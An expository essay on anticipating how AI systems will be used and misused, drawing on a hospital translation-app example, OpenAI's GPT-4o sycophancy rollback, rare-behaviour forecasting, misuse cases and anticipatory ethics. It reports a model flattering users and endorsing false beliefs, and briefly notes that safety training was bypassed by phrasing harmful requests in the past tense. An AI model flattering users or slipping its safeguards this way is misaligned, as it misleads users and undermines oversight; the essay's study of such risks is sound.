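# Scenarios and simulation for foreseeing how AI systems will be used and misused

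## What designers try to foresee, and why it is hard

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff try to predict how people will use it, how it will respond and who may be harmed. They write short scenarios of possible uses, ask future users what worries them, pay testers to attack the system, use one program to simulate another's users, and run old conversations through the new model to see how it replies. Scenario writing comes from technology assessment and futures studies, which are decades older than chatbots. In their present form, simulated users and replayed conversations rely on language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

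### A tourist app in a hospital

Suppose a company builds a translation app for tourists. Its designers expect people to use it for menus, street signs and at hotel desks, and they test it on sentences of that sort. Then a nurse uses the app on a personal phone to ask a patient about allergies.

Something close to this has already happened with Google Translate and ChatGPT. Van Kolfschooten, Goosen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare* that neither tool has a medical purpose. OpenAI's usage policy of January 2025 also ruled out tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Clinicians use such tools anyway. In one small group of 46 clinicians in the United Kingdom, 76.1% used online translation platforms with patients. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*,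 a 2024 report by Lucas Nunes Vieira of the University of Bristol, covers a much larger survey of 2,520 professionals in health and social care, the law, the emergency services and the police. A third had used machine translation at work, most often face to face. In *Critical Language Barriers*, a later presentation of the survey, Nunes Vieira gives figures of 58% for use on personal devices and 72% for lack of training. Hospital managers would have had trouble noticing this use, and an app's designers would have had even more.

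The case contains three things that designers might have foreseen, and knowing one of them gives little help with the others.

User conduct covers who opens the app, for what purpose, and what they do when they doubt it. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that clinicians who distrust a translation translate it back into their own language to see whether it still makes sense, or look for non-verbal signs that the patient has understood. Testing the app on menus would not have revealed this behavior.

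System behaviour is what the app produces when someone types or speaks to it. *Google Translate should not be relied on for discharge instructions, report suggests*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a 2021 study in which 20 native speakers judged translations of 400 common emergency-room instructions. They found 94% accurate in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, found both Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 at least 90% accurate, sentence by sentence, in Spanish and Chinese, and less accurate in Russian. An engineer can measure this accuracy before release, but only if someone has thought to test discharge instructions and languages such as Armenian.

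A translation app can also affect people who don't use it. The patient never touches the phone, yet may agree to a procedure because of a mistranslation, and details of the illness may end up on a company's servers. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues treat both as threats to patients' rights. Interpreters could also be affected, even if every translation were correct. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice* (2025) cites an Irish study in which 61% of general practitioners used Google Translate, and warns that the habit may displace interpreter bookings.

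Official classifications group risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, sorts emerging risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The nurse's decision to open the app, on which everything that follows depends, has no obvious place in that scheme, since the nurse means well and the app has not malfunctioned.

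### Terms, and what a language model is

An intended use is one the designers built the system for, such as ordering dinner abroad with the translation app. Any other use is unintended, and many unintended uses do good. Misuse is use for a harmful end, as when a swindler uses the app to write to victims in a language the swindler cannot speak. The legal concept of foreseeable misuse is broader. A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system or is affected by its use, including both the patient and the interpreter.

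A scenario is a short account of a possible future situation in which particular people use a system or are affected by it. A simulation runs part of such a situation. The real system produces the replies, while a person or a program stands in for the user. The stand-in may work from a persona, a written description of someone's goals, background and manner, such as a tired night nurse whose Polish is poor. In red-teaming, people or models deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. These methods produce many replies, so developers use graders, which are models or people that label whether each reply shows a particular kind of misbehaviour.

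A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. In a chat, the text is the conversation so far and the continuation is the next reply. The model's words are usually chosen partly at random, so it can refuse a question a thousand times and give a dangerous answer to the same question once. Because the model needs only the preceding text, a tester can give it the opening of a user's past conversation and see what it would have said. This is the idea behind deployment simulation. The ability to continue any text also lets a model write scenarios, play a persona or act as a grader.

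The model is only part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some systems also include filters that block harmful requests. Testing the model alone can therefore miss both faults and protections in the finished product.

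### Why foresight is hard

The basic difficulty is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies who described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

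The second half of the dilemma applies fully to habits and institutions, even where the code is easy to change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company finished the release on a Friday and began a full rollback on the Monday, which took about a day. Few technologies can be reversed that quickly. But a company can only roll back what it still controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone may download, and changing the software won't bring back the interpreters a hospital has stopped calling. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that rapid adoption makes systems more likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined them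 properly.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep regulation flexible enough to follow events, or try early on to predict the different futures that a technology may bring. Collingridge emphasized flexibility, which meant keeping options open and decisions correctable. Most methods for testing AI systems before release rely instead on prediction, which has a poor record. The philosopher Philip Brey concedes in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017) that foresight studies have often been completely wrong about how people would use a technology, but considers them more reliable over one to five years than over thirty. That is somewhat reassuring for a company deciding on a release, which mostly needs to know about the next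 few months.

Uses are harder to foresee when a product can do almost anything. Brey separates stand-alone technologies, such as the quartz clock, from enabling ones, such as the steam engine, which spread through many industries and raise different problems in each. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case of an enabling technology. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT specifically for translation, but it can translate, and it can also draft a will or talk someone through a divorce. With so many uses, it is very hard to design tests for every possible failure, and evaluators tend to narrow what they examine. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes them for collapsing the variety of real users into a single "use case" and then recording only prompts and responses.

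The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of what tests before release can miss. Models that researchers trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, stayed about the same. The report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

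Users also adapt to the tools they get. The clinicians who translate sentences back and forth invented that method because the tool gave them no other check. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A forecast based on the previous year's users would have given this use too little weight. Hostile users adapt faster. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

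The worst cases, finally, may be too rare to show up in a test. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They give each query *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of drawing the harmful behaviour. The chance of at least one harmful reply to *n* queries is then

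1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, so the developer would probably find nothing wrong and release the model in good faith. Over a billion queries, the model would produce around 10,000 harmful replies.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each test query, even when the model's actual reply was harmless, and then look at the ten most dangerous queries. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the danger of the worst query rises in a nearly straight line as the number of queries grows, so they extend the line beyond the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, in tests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor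 of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide where to look, but too imprecise to serve as an accident rate. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it can forecast the risk from many more users like those represented in the test, but not from different kinds of users.

Some user behavior is also so rare that small tests can miss it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The Decoder calculated that this comes to 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. A tester who sampled 500 users at random would expect to find fewer than one of them.

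### From imagined uses to a decision on release

The methods form a rough sequence. Someone imagines how a system might be used, someone judges which uses would be wrong or harmful, testers act out the uses on a working system, graders measure how often it gives bad replies, and managers decide whether to release it. Each step needs a different kind of input.

| Step | Typical methods | What it needs | What it mostly informs |
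|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine uses | Written scenarios, threat modelling | A description of the product, people who know the setting, records of past incidents | User conduct, consequences for others |
| Judge them | Ethical analysis, discussion with stakeholders | The scenarios, and values to judge them by | Consequences for others |
| Act them out | Simulated users, red-teaming | A working model, personas or goals for an attack | System behaviour |
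| Measure how often | Graders, replay of past conversations | A working model, many realistic prompts, a definition of the fault | System behaviour |
| Decide | Release review | The results so far, and a view of how much risk is acceptable | The release itself |

Threat modelling is a structured way to map how a risk could arise. Meta, for example, uses it to anticipate how people might misuse its models.

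In practice teams go back and forth between the steps, and the links between them can fail. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI did not measure a harm it had already imagined. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed data, had expert testers talk with the model and tried it on a small number of users. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the other results looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released the update.

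A team's ability to measure behaviour before release also depends on the data it already has. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from real traffic. Even at that size, the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still relies on red-teaming for those. A company making its first translation app has no past conversations to replay. It could use a public collection, but those conversations come from users of another product. OpenAI found one such collection informative, though less accurate than its own recent data. For the rest, the company must rely on scenarios, personas and testers, which all start from what someone on the project can imagine. It gets its own traffic only after release, when the nurses may already be in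 the habit of using the app, so testing also faces Collingridge's dilemma.

Past traffic also lets developers estimate how often a model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a research paper on the replay method, treats an evaluation as a forecast that anyone with the later data can check. The developer states an expected rate of misbehaviour before release, then compares it with the rate users actually encounter. A scenario about a nurse and a patient gives no such rate, but readers can judge whether it is plausible and whether it would have led a design team to test different sentences.

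## Writing down how a system will be used and misused

Designers build their guesses about users into a product, whether or not they write them down. If the makers of the tourist app picture someone holding a menu, they will favour short phrases, large type and the languages of popular destinations. Sociologists and philosophers of technology have studied such guesses since the early 1990s, mostly in doors, roads and electrical equipment. Software engineers developed ways to write the guesses down before building anything, so that other people can find the mistakes in them.

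### The user a designer imagines

In a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), the sociologist Madeleine Akrich called these built-in guesses a script. She argued that designers imagine people with particular tastes, skills, motives and political prejudices, assume that morals, science and the economy will develop in particular ways, and "inscribe" these predictions in the technical details of the object. Some scripts are easy to read. For example, a two-handled hoe from Angola suits a woman carrying a child on her back, and a labourer's stake with a single point takes two people to drive in.

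Akrich's main example is a solar lighting kit. A French government agency wanted to promote new energy sources in poorer countries and help French solar cell makers find a market. The kit had a panel, a battery and a lamp. It looked simple in Paris, but Akrich found that people in Africa could hardly use it. The wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so owners could not adapt the kit to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or batteries. The contractor who installed the kits forbade owners to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year. The only switch was on the lamp, which was usually out of reach.

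Each of these decisions had a reason. The odd plugs and watertight batteries kept people from tampering with the kit, longer wires would have reduced its performance, and a separate switch would have given people another way into the circuit. The designers wanted a kit that could not fail because they had to satisfy the agency and the government receiving the gift, neither of which would use the lamp. They did not mean to shut users out, but the kit suited only docile users, and the real users needed to fit it to their homes and get it repaired.

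Akrich realised that the plugs mattered only after leaving Paris, when real people used a kit designed for imagined users. Akrich therefore insists that anyone studying a technology must move back and forth between the user the designer imagined and the real user, since neither point of view is enough. Where a technology is so well established that its users follow the script without noticing, Akrich recommends looking at manuals, contracts, disputes and breakdowns, or following the device to a distant country. An AI developer has comparable material in complaints, support requests and a system's first weeks in a new market.

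The same comparison can expose misuse. Schulz-Schaeffer retells another of Akrich's cases in *Affordance, Role, and Script as Complementary Concepts of Artefact-User Interaction*. An electricity meter measured consumption correctly, but customers discovered they could stop it by tapping it and use electricity without paying.

### Handing a task to a thing

Bruno Latour's contribution to the same book, *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), adds the idea of delegation, in which people hand a task to an object. Suppose a town wants drivers to slow down on a street where children play. It can put up a sign, station a police officer there, or build a concrete speed bump, which the French call a *gendarme couché* (a policeman lying down). The official who orders the bump continues to influence traffic long after leaving the scene. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2005), in *Artifacts and Attachment*,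 points out that the bump also changes the driver's reason for slowing down from the children's safety to the car's shock absorbers, which even an irresponsible driver wants to protect.

Latour suggests finding out what an object does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall, then brick it up again. The same exercise works for the translation app. A human interpreter translates, but also asks a speaker to repeat an unclear sentence and notices when a listener looks puzzled. The app only translates, so whoever is holding the phone has to do the rest.

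Latour describes the same drawback in a door with a powerful spring. Regular visitors learn to slip through quickly, but strangers get a bloody nose. Such a crude mechanism "presupposes a skilled human user". An app that doesn't indicate uncertainty likewise needs a user who knows when to doubt it. Clinicians who translate a sentence back into their own language supply that skill themselves.

Users can also refuse the role a designer gives them. Latour describes having a mechanic disconnect the sensor that kept a car from starting until the driver had buckled the seat belt, and he warns of a gap between "the prescribed user and the user-in-the-flesh". The gap can be very large or almost nothing, and a designer can't tell which at the design stage.

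### What a design makes easier, and what it brings into view

In a later article, *Materializing Morality* (2006), Verbeek treats scripts as one part of technological mediation, which covers all the ways a thing in use shapes what people do and perceive.

A design shapes people's actions by inviting some behaviour (making it easier or more attractive) and inhibiting other behaviour (making it harder). A plastic coffee cup invites people to throw it away because it won't survive many washes. The effects can reach well beyond the task. Someone who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up regularly eating instant meals alone.

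A design also shapes perception by amplifying some aspects of reality and reducing others, a distinction Verbeek takes from the American philosopher Don Ihde. An infrared camera hides most of what the naked eye sees in a tree but reveals whether the tree is healthy. Ultrasound makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Once a scan is available, parents experience the pregnancy partly as a question of health and disease, and they have a decision to make. Because people act on what they perceive, the mediation of perception matters morally too.

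Both pairs of terms apply to the translation app. It amplifies the plain content of a sentence and reduces tone, hesitation and any ambiguity in the words. The user sees one finished sentence. The app also invites a nurse to ask the patient now, and makes finding an interpreter seem less worth the effort.

None of these effects is fixed, because the same device can become a different thing in a different setting, a property Ihde calls multistability. According to Verbeek, inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter for people who were hard of hearing or blind. The telephone later let people keep up relationships over long distances, but only because they had come to use it for conversation.

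Verbeek concludes that mediation has three sources. Designers contribute what they inscribe or delegate. Users contribute their interpretation of the technology and the uses they find for it. The technology itself contributes effects that nobody designed into it, even when people use it as intended. Revolving doors, for example, keep out draughts, as their designers wanted, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek therefore finds inscription and delegation too simple as explanations, since both trace a technology's effects back to its designer.

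Emergent effects deserve particular attention in language models because developers train most of a model's behaviour into it rather than writing it line by line. GPT-4o flattered people, for example, though OpenAI did not intend it to. A developer who examines only its own intentions and its users' habits would miss this kind of fault.

Schulz-Schaeffer reviews a similar complaint from critics of the script concept, that it overrates the designer and suits only simple tools, since most devices now belong to larger systems with many kinds of users. The concept works best for something like an egg separator, a rubber bulb that the cook squeezes, holds over the yolk and releases. But Schulz-Schaeffer observes that software with many purposes is full of single-purpose tools, such as spell-checkers. This helps with AI products, because although a general chatbot has no single script, its voice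 mode, upload button and memory each come with assumptions about who will use them and why, and a team can examine those one at a time.

### Imagining the effects, alone or in company

Designers can try to predict mediation by imagining the product in use and asking what it will invite, inhibit, amplify and reduce. They then change the design accordingly. Verbeek illustrates this with Eternally Yours, a group of Dutch industrial designers who worried that people throw most products away long before they wear out, and who looked for ways to make owners grow attached to their things. Sigrid Smits designed a couch with an invisible pattern stitched into its velour covering that gradually appears as the couch wears. Sven Adolph designed a heater that people have to sit around, as they would a campfire, and whose ceramic shells they must arrange to direct the warmth. Both objects show that designers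 can aim at an effect on behaviour, but Verbeek gives no figures on whether people kept them longer than other couches and heaters.

The more systematic option is constructive technology assessment. While a technology is still under development, designers, companies, users, pressure groups and other interested parties meet to assess its design and try to agree on changes. The method is based on a comparison with evolution. Developers produce variations, and the market and government regulation select among them. Unlike nature, developers can anticipate which variations will be selected, and the meetings help them do so. The assessment is called "constructive" because it happens early enough to change the product.

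Verbeek thinks that the method examines how people and their interests shape a design, but pays too little attention to how the finished technology will shape people. A group could settle the translation app's price, privacy terms and languages without ever asking what happens to a conversation when one person is looking at a screen. Verbeek's augmented version has the participants ask that question and gives them all the vocabulary of mediation to answer it. With more people looking for effects, the group is likely to find more of them.

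Verbeek acknowledges that designers can imagine possible uses but cannot fully predict the real ones, and that even the augmented meetings "cannot possibly cover all emergent mediating roles". The participants must still imagine a product that none of them has lived with. A group with a wheelchair user in it would probably have caught the problem with revolving doors. Any group would have been less likely to predict, from a description of a microwave oven, that people would eat instant dinners alone.

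### Freedom and democracy

Designers who can foresee how a product will influence people's behavior can also influence it on purpose. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis argued that they should. Instead of lecturing one another about long showers and unpaid fares, people could rely on water-saving showerheads and turnstiles. Critics in the Netherlands answered that this attacked human freedom, and even dignity. They argued that a passenger who pays because a turnstile blocks the way has not chosen to be honest, so the act has no moral worth. They also saw a threat to democracy, since engineers would be deciding questions that belong to elected politicians.

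Verbeek answers the charge about freedom by arguing that laws also restrict people, and few object to the ban on murder. Technologies influence behaviour anyway, so designers should give that influence a desirable form. They can also do so gently. Adolph's heater doesn't force people to sit around it the way a speed bump forces drivers to slow down.

Verbeek concedes more on democracy, since the design of a showerhead doesn't go through a democratic procedure as laws do in parliament. But designers who ignore their products' influence still exercise it, without involving anyone else, and Verbeek considers that a form of technocracy too. The remedy is to make the choice democratic, which is another reason to prefer the augmented meetings to the lone designer.

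The reply answers the view that designers should leave behaviour alone, because designers can't avoid influencing it. It is less convincing as an account of democracy. Citizens can read a law and campaign against it, but few users know which defaults a company has chosen for them. Someone must also decide who counts as an interested party, and a company that sells an app in a hundred countries can invite only a tiny fraction of the people it affects.

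### Scenarios and misuse cases

Designers of computer systems have a form to fill in, the written scenario, which neither the philosophers nor the sociologists supply. Carroll, in *Five reasons for scenario-based design*, argues that scenarios prompt developers to reflect on their work while they are doing it. Scenarios are concrete enough to discuss and loose enough to change with the design, and they let people look at the same interaction from several points of view. A sentence such as "the app supports conversation" gives a team little to disagree about, but if it describes a tired nurse asking about penicillin at three in the morning, someone may ask what happens when the patient nods without understanding.

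Scenarios of this kind usually describe what a system should do. Security engineers also need to know what it should not do, which customers rarely volunteer as a list of requirements. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, two Norwegian computer scientists, proposed the misuse case in 2000 as a way to describe this. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, they define it as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for an organisation or some other stakeholder. The person who starts it is the "mis-actor". Their definition includes accidents, so it is broader than the usual meaning of misuse.

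The main example is an online shop. A criminal taps the network, obtains the shop operator's password and logs in with the operator's powers. The template has entries for the steps the criminal takes, the skills required, the worst outcome, and what each stakeholder could lose. The shop may lose sales and the public's confidence, and customers may lose their privacy or their credit card numbers. The template also covers preconditions, the facts about the system that make the attack possible. One precondition in this example is that the operator can log in over the network. Preconditions are useful to know because removing one stops the attack. The template also lists "capture points", the places where someone could prevent or detect the misuse.

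Sindre and Opdahl recommend starting with ordinary uses, because a system with no uses can't be misused. The team then adds the likely mis-actors, named as precisely as possible. "Competitor" is more helpful than "attacker" because it suggests a motive. The team then checks which ordinary functions each misuse relies on. In the online shop, for example, someone can flood the system by repeatedly registering new customers.

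At this stage the team records only that the misuse must not happen. Engineers choose the defence later, during design, when they can compare costs. If a convenient but unnecessary function makes a serious attack possible, its cost includes defending against that attack, and the team may do better to drop the function.

A defence also gives attackers a reason to look for another opening, so Sindre and Opdahl suggest repeating the analysis once the team has tentatively chosen its defences. *Misuse Cases*, an article on the same technique, compares this to chess. For example, if a thief threatens to steal a car, the driver needs a lock, and the analyst then considers what the thief will do about the lock.

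When Sindre and Opdahl published the template, they had tried it only on small examples and called for tests in industry. By the time of their review, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (2008), other researchers had extended the technique and evaluated it empirically. Apart from those results, writing a sequence down is useful because each step is a claim about what someone can do, which a colleague can dispute.

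### One translation app, three scenarios

The table uses the tourist app as an invented example. It combines an ordinary scenario with the most useful parts of the misuse template, and applies the same questions to an intended use, a well-meant use the designers did not plan, and a fraud.

| | Dinner abroad | A police front desk | Fraud in many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A diner who cannot read the menu | An officer, with a visitor reporting a missing car | A small group that sends false messages |
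| Goal | Order a meal | Take a statement without waiting for an interpreter | Persuade strangers to send money |
| Setting | A noisy room with a weak signal | A counter late at night | Any place with a connection, with victims in a dozen countries |
| Steps | Photograph the menu, choose a dish, show the waiter a sentence | Speak in turns, read the translation, copy it into the report | Write a message, translate it many times, translate and answer the replies |
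| What the system contributes | A quick, readable sentence | One reading of an ambiguous word | Fluent text in languages the group cannot write |
| Where someone could interrupt it | The waiter looks puzzled, or the diner points at a dish | The officer checks the wording before filing the report | The developer notices unusual volume, or a bank questions the payment |
| Who may come to harm | The diner | A relative whom the report calls a thief | The people who pay |
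| Design choice it changes | Show one answer in large type, and work offline | Keep the original words beside the translation and mark other meanings | Limit bulk translation for new accounts |

The restaurant scenario supports the design the team probably had in mind, because a diner wants one quick answer and a list of alternative translations would get in the way. But if the diner asks whether a dish contains peanuts, a mistranslated reply could cause a medical emergency. So the team should test questions and answers about ingredients as well as the names of dishes.

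The same simplicity causes trouble at the police desk. Suppose the visitor uses a verb that can mean either "took" or "stole" to say that a brother has the car. The app displays "stole", and the officer types it into the report. The brother, who has never seen the app, is now a suspect, even though the visitor told the truth and the officer acted in good faith. In Verbeek's terms, the app has amplified one meaning and reduced the other to nothing. If it kept the original sentence and marked the doubtful verb, the officer could ask another question, and an interpreter could check the report later.

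That change has its own drawbacks. Extra meanings would slow the diner down, so the team might show them only in a separate conversation mode. Keeping the original words creates a record of a police statement, which the app should perhaps store only on the phone.

The team could instead forbid official use in its terms and conditions. This would be like the road sign in Latour's example, and busy officers may pay it as little attention as drivers pay the sign. For something closer to the speed bump, the team could use a screen to ask users, when they try to export a long conversation, whether a qualified interpreter has checked it. Anticipatory ethics addresses moral questions such as whether the police should take statements this way at all.

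The fraud scenario leads the team to a different part of the product. The group uses the app exactly as the diner does, to translate a sentence, and a false request to pay a delivery fee can match a genuine one word for word. A filter that checks each message on its own would therefore miss many frauds and block honest messages. The pattern of use is more revealing, for instance when a new account translates one message into thirty languages and then handles hundreds of replies. Tourists also hardly need bulk translation. By Sindre and Opdahl's reasoning, the team should consider the cost of policing it before deciding to offer it.

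If the team keeps the feature and limits it for new accounts, the group's obvious next move is to open many accounts. The team could then look for accounts that share a payment card or a device, but this means collecting more information about everyone. An aid organisation that translates a flood warning into twenty languages on its first day would also hit the limit, so it needs a quick way to ask for an exception.

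## From a foreseen use to a moral judgement

A scenario about police using a translation app can show that a mistranslated verb might make someone's brother a suspect. The police would still have to decide whether to accept that risk to spare a visitor a long wait for an interpreter, and the app's designers would have to decide what they owe the brother. Anticipatory ethics addresses such questions by morally assessing a technology through its possible future forms and uses.

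*Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) proposed a procedure for assessing the ethics of technologies still in development, called anticipatory technology ethics. The main obstacle is uncertainty. Some problems come with every version of a technology. People knew early on, for example, that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, whatever the reactor looked like. Brey considers an assessment limited to such problems reliable but too narrow, because many others depend on a particular product and the people who use it. Ethicists therefore have to forecast products and uses too, and some of their forecasts will be wrong.

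### Technology, artifact and application

Brey's analysis has three levels. The technology level concerns a group of related techniques, regardless of the products made with them. The artifact level concerns the products and procedures those techniques produce, such as the bombs and smoke detectors that came from nuclear technology. The application level concerns one way of using a product, for a given purpose, in a given setting or by a given group.

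In a companion paper, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012), Brey lists the kinds of ethical issues to look for. A technology or an artifact may be controversial in itself, as genetic engineering is for people who object to any manipulation of DNA. It may cause harm in nearly every use, as a petrol car does by emitting greenhouse gases. Or it may carry a foreseeable risk, such as someone tracking a smartphone's owner. For an application, the ethicist considers whether its purpose is right, what unintended effects it has on users, and how it affects everyone else, such as neighbours who breathe a factory's fumes.

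Knowing the level at which a problem arises helps in finding a remedy. Redesigning one product won't remove a problem that lies in the technology itself, but if the problem lies in a single application, the maker may be able to restrict that use and leave the others alone.

Each level also calls for different sources. Engineers can describe a technology and the techniques likely to come next. For artifacts and applications, Brey recommends existing forecasts, followed by surveys and round tables that include historians, sociologists and marketing experts as well as engineers. Even science fiction can supply ideas, if someone checks that they are feasible.

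### From a value to a design change

Once the ethicist has descriptions of the likely products and uses, they compare these with a list of values to identify moral problems. A word like "privacy" is too vague for this, so Brey first translates each value into conditions that either hold or don't. If information privacy is the right to control access to information about oneself, the ethicist can check whether a planned product will give people that control.

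Brey's checklist has four headings: harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. Brey admits that any list is incomplete. Most lists, for example, would omit the rights that some ethicists have proposed for robots. The analyst should therefore also read the literature, listen to stakeholders and take moral intuitions seriously.

In the evaluation stage, the ethicist judges each problem on the list by considering how serious it is, how likely it is to matter in practice, and which other values weigh against it. A house full of sensors invades its occupants' privacy, but it may also summon help when one of them falls. Brey offers no formula for weighing privacy against safety, so the judgement depends heavily on the analyst's arguments.

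Three optional steps turn the moral judgement into action. Design feedback changes the product, for example by encrypting the sensor data or storing less of it. Responsibility assignment settles what designers, retailers, government agencies and users must each do. Governance produces recommendations to policymakers on problems that a company can't or won't solve alone.

### A search engine that answers in its own words

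Suppose a company plans a search engine that writes an answer to each question instead of listing pages, and its team works through Brey's levels before launch. Real products of this kind have made some notorious mistakes.

At the technology level, a language model composes sentences that nobody wrote, so a false one may have no author who believed it and can defend it. This accountability problem is inherent in the technique. Any product that relies on the technique will also probably give some false answers, which read as smoothly as the true ones. The engineers can tell the team about both problems without a forecast.

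The single written answer, on the other hand, is a decision about the artifact. The same model could pick out useful passages and link to the pages they come from. The company's choice of a written answer makes people less likely, in almost every search, to notice that sources disagree or to visit the sites that produced the information. In Verbeek's terms, the design amplifies one answer and reduces the others.

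At the application level, the team has to look at particular people. A searcher who wants the capital of Mongolia needs one word, but one who asks whether two medicines are safe together may be harmed by a wrong answer. The second searcher also has an interest in forming an independent opinion, which Brey lists under autonomy. The team could translate autonomy into three conditions: the searcher can see where each claim comes from, can tell when the sources disagree, and can easily reach the sources.

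Suppose a search engine's written answers use test results from a small hiking boot website funded by advertising, and searchers buy the boots without visiting the site. The publisher's claim is partly about property and partly about the fair distribution of benefits. Searchers also have a stake, because if such sites close, nobody will test next year's boots. A fair arrangement would at least let publishers keep their work out of the written answers without disappearing from search results.

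Finally, a teacher shares a name with a convicted fraudster, and the engine merges the two into one biography. The teacher may never have used the engine, and may learn of the answer only after losing a job offer. Brey's checklist doesn't list reputation. An analyst could reach it through the entries on psychological harm and dignity, or through the human rights declarations that Brey includes by reference, but a hurried analyst might miss it. The condition here is that the teacher can discover the error and get it corrected, and that the correction still holds when someone words the question differently.

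These interests then conflict during evaluation. More sources would help the searcher and the publisher but make the answer slower to read, which defeats much of its purpose. Refusing to answer questions about private individuals would protect the teacher but inconvenience a tenant checking whether a landlord has a record of fraud. Average accuracy is a poor guide because millions of searchers each save a few seconds, while the teacher is severely harmed and gets nothing in return.

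A reasonable judgement is that the engine shouldn't compose biographies of private people, because the teacher has no way to prevent a false answer, while the tenant can still read the original pages with a few clicks. For medical questions, the team could show the source's own words beside each claim. Given this judgement, the tests should also include names that several people share.

The company is responsible if its system mixes up two people, and a newspaper is responsible for a mistake in its own article. Searchers should check a serious accusation before acting on it, but the company can't fairly rely on them to do so if it has hidden the sources. How much publishers deserve for their work is harder to settle through design, and probably needs bargaining or legislation.

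The cases depend on forecasts to different degrees. The objection to false biographies holds even if they are rare. The publisher's complaint depends much more on the prediction that people who get an answer will stop clicking. If they kept clicking, most of the financial harm would disappear.

### Norms that change with the technology

Brey developed this procedure partly by criticising three others. One was ethical technology assessment, which Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2006. It involves repeated conversations with a technology's developers, from early research until after launch, using a checklist of nine issues such as privacy, sustainability and the distribution of power. Brey objects that Palm and Hansson don't specify what information to collect or how to analyse it, and that their list leaves out autonomy, dignity and informed consent. Still, its frequent short-range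 checks suit a search engine that changes every few weeks. In *Ethics and technology assessment* (2024), Hansson continues to favour modest forecasts, advising ethicists to follow technology assessment in concentrating on reasonably plausible futures.

ETICA, a European project on emerging information technologies, relied more on documents. Its researchers gathered ethical issues from government, academic and company texts, ranked them, and drew up advice for policymakers. Brey took the stages of identification, evaluation and governance from ETICA, but doubts its evidence. Many of the texts didn't use the methods of futures research, and Brey thinks the researchers should have examined the texts' predictions critically before combining them.

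Techno-ethical scenarios differ from both in treating morality as something that changes. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding (2011) observe that many forecasting tools focus on measurable effects on health, safety and the environment. Technology also has "soft" impacts on people's roles, identities and moral norms. By the time a technology is part of everyday life, people may judge it by norms that it helped to form. For example, privacy may matter less to people whose personal information is widely available. An assessment that applies today's norms to a society twenty years ahead could therefore misjudge what its members will accept or resent.

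The scenario writer begins by describing the technology and the present moral landscape, including how people settled earlier controversies. The writer then sets out the promises that supporters make, the objections that critics are likely to raise, and the replies to those objections, drawing on arguments that recur in disputes about new technologies. Finally, the writer judges which resolution is most plausible and tells the story of how society reached it. Boenink and colleagues did this for medical experiments on humans, in a scenario set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030.

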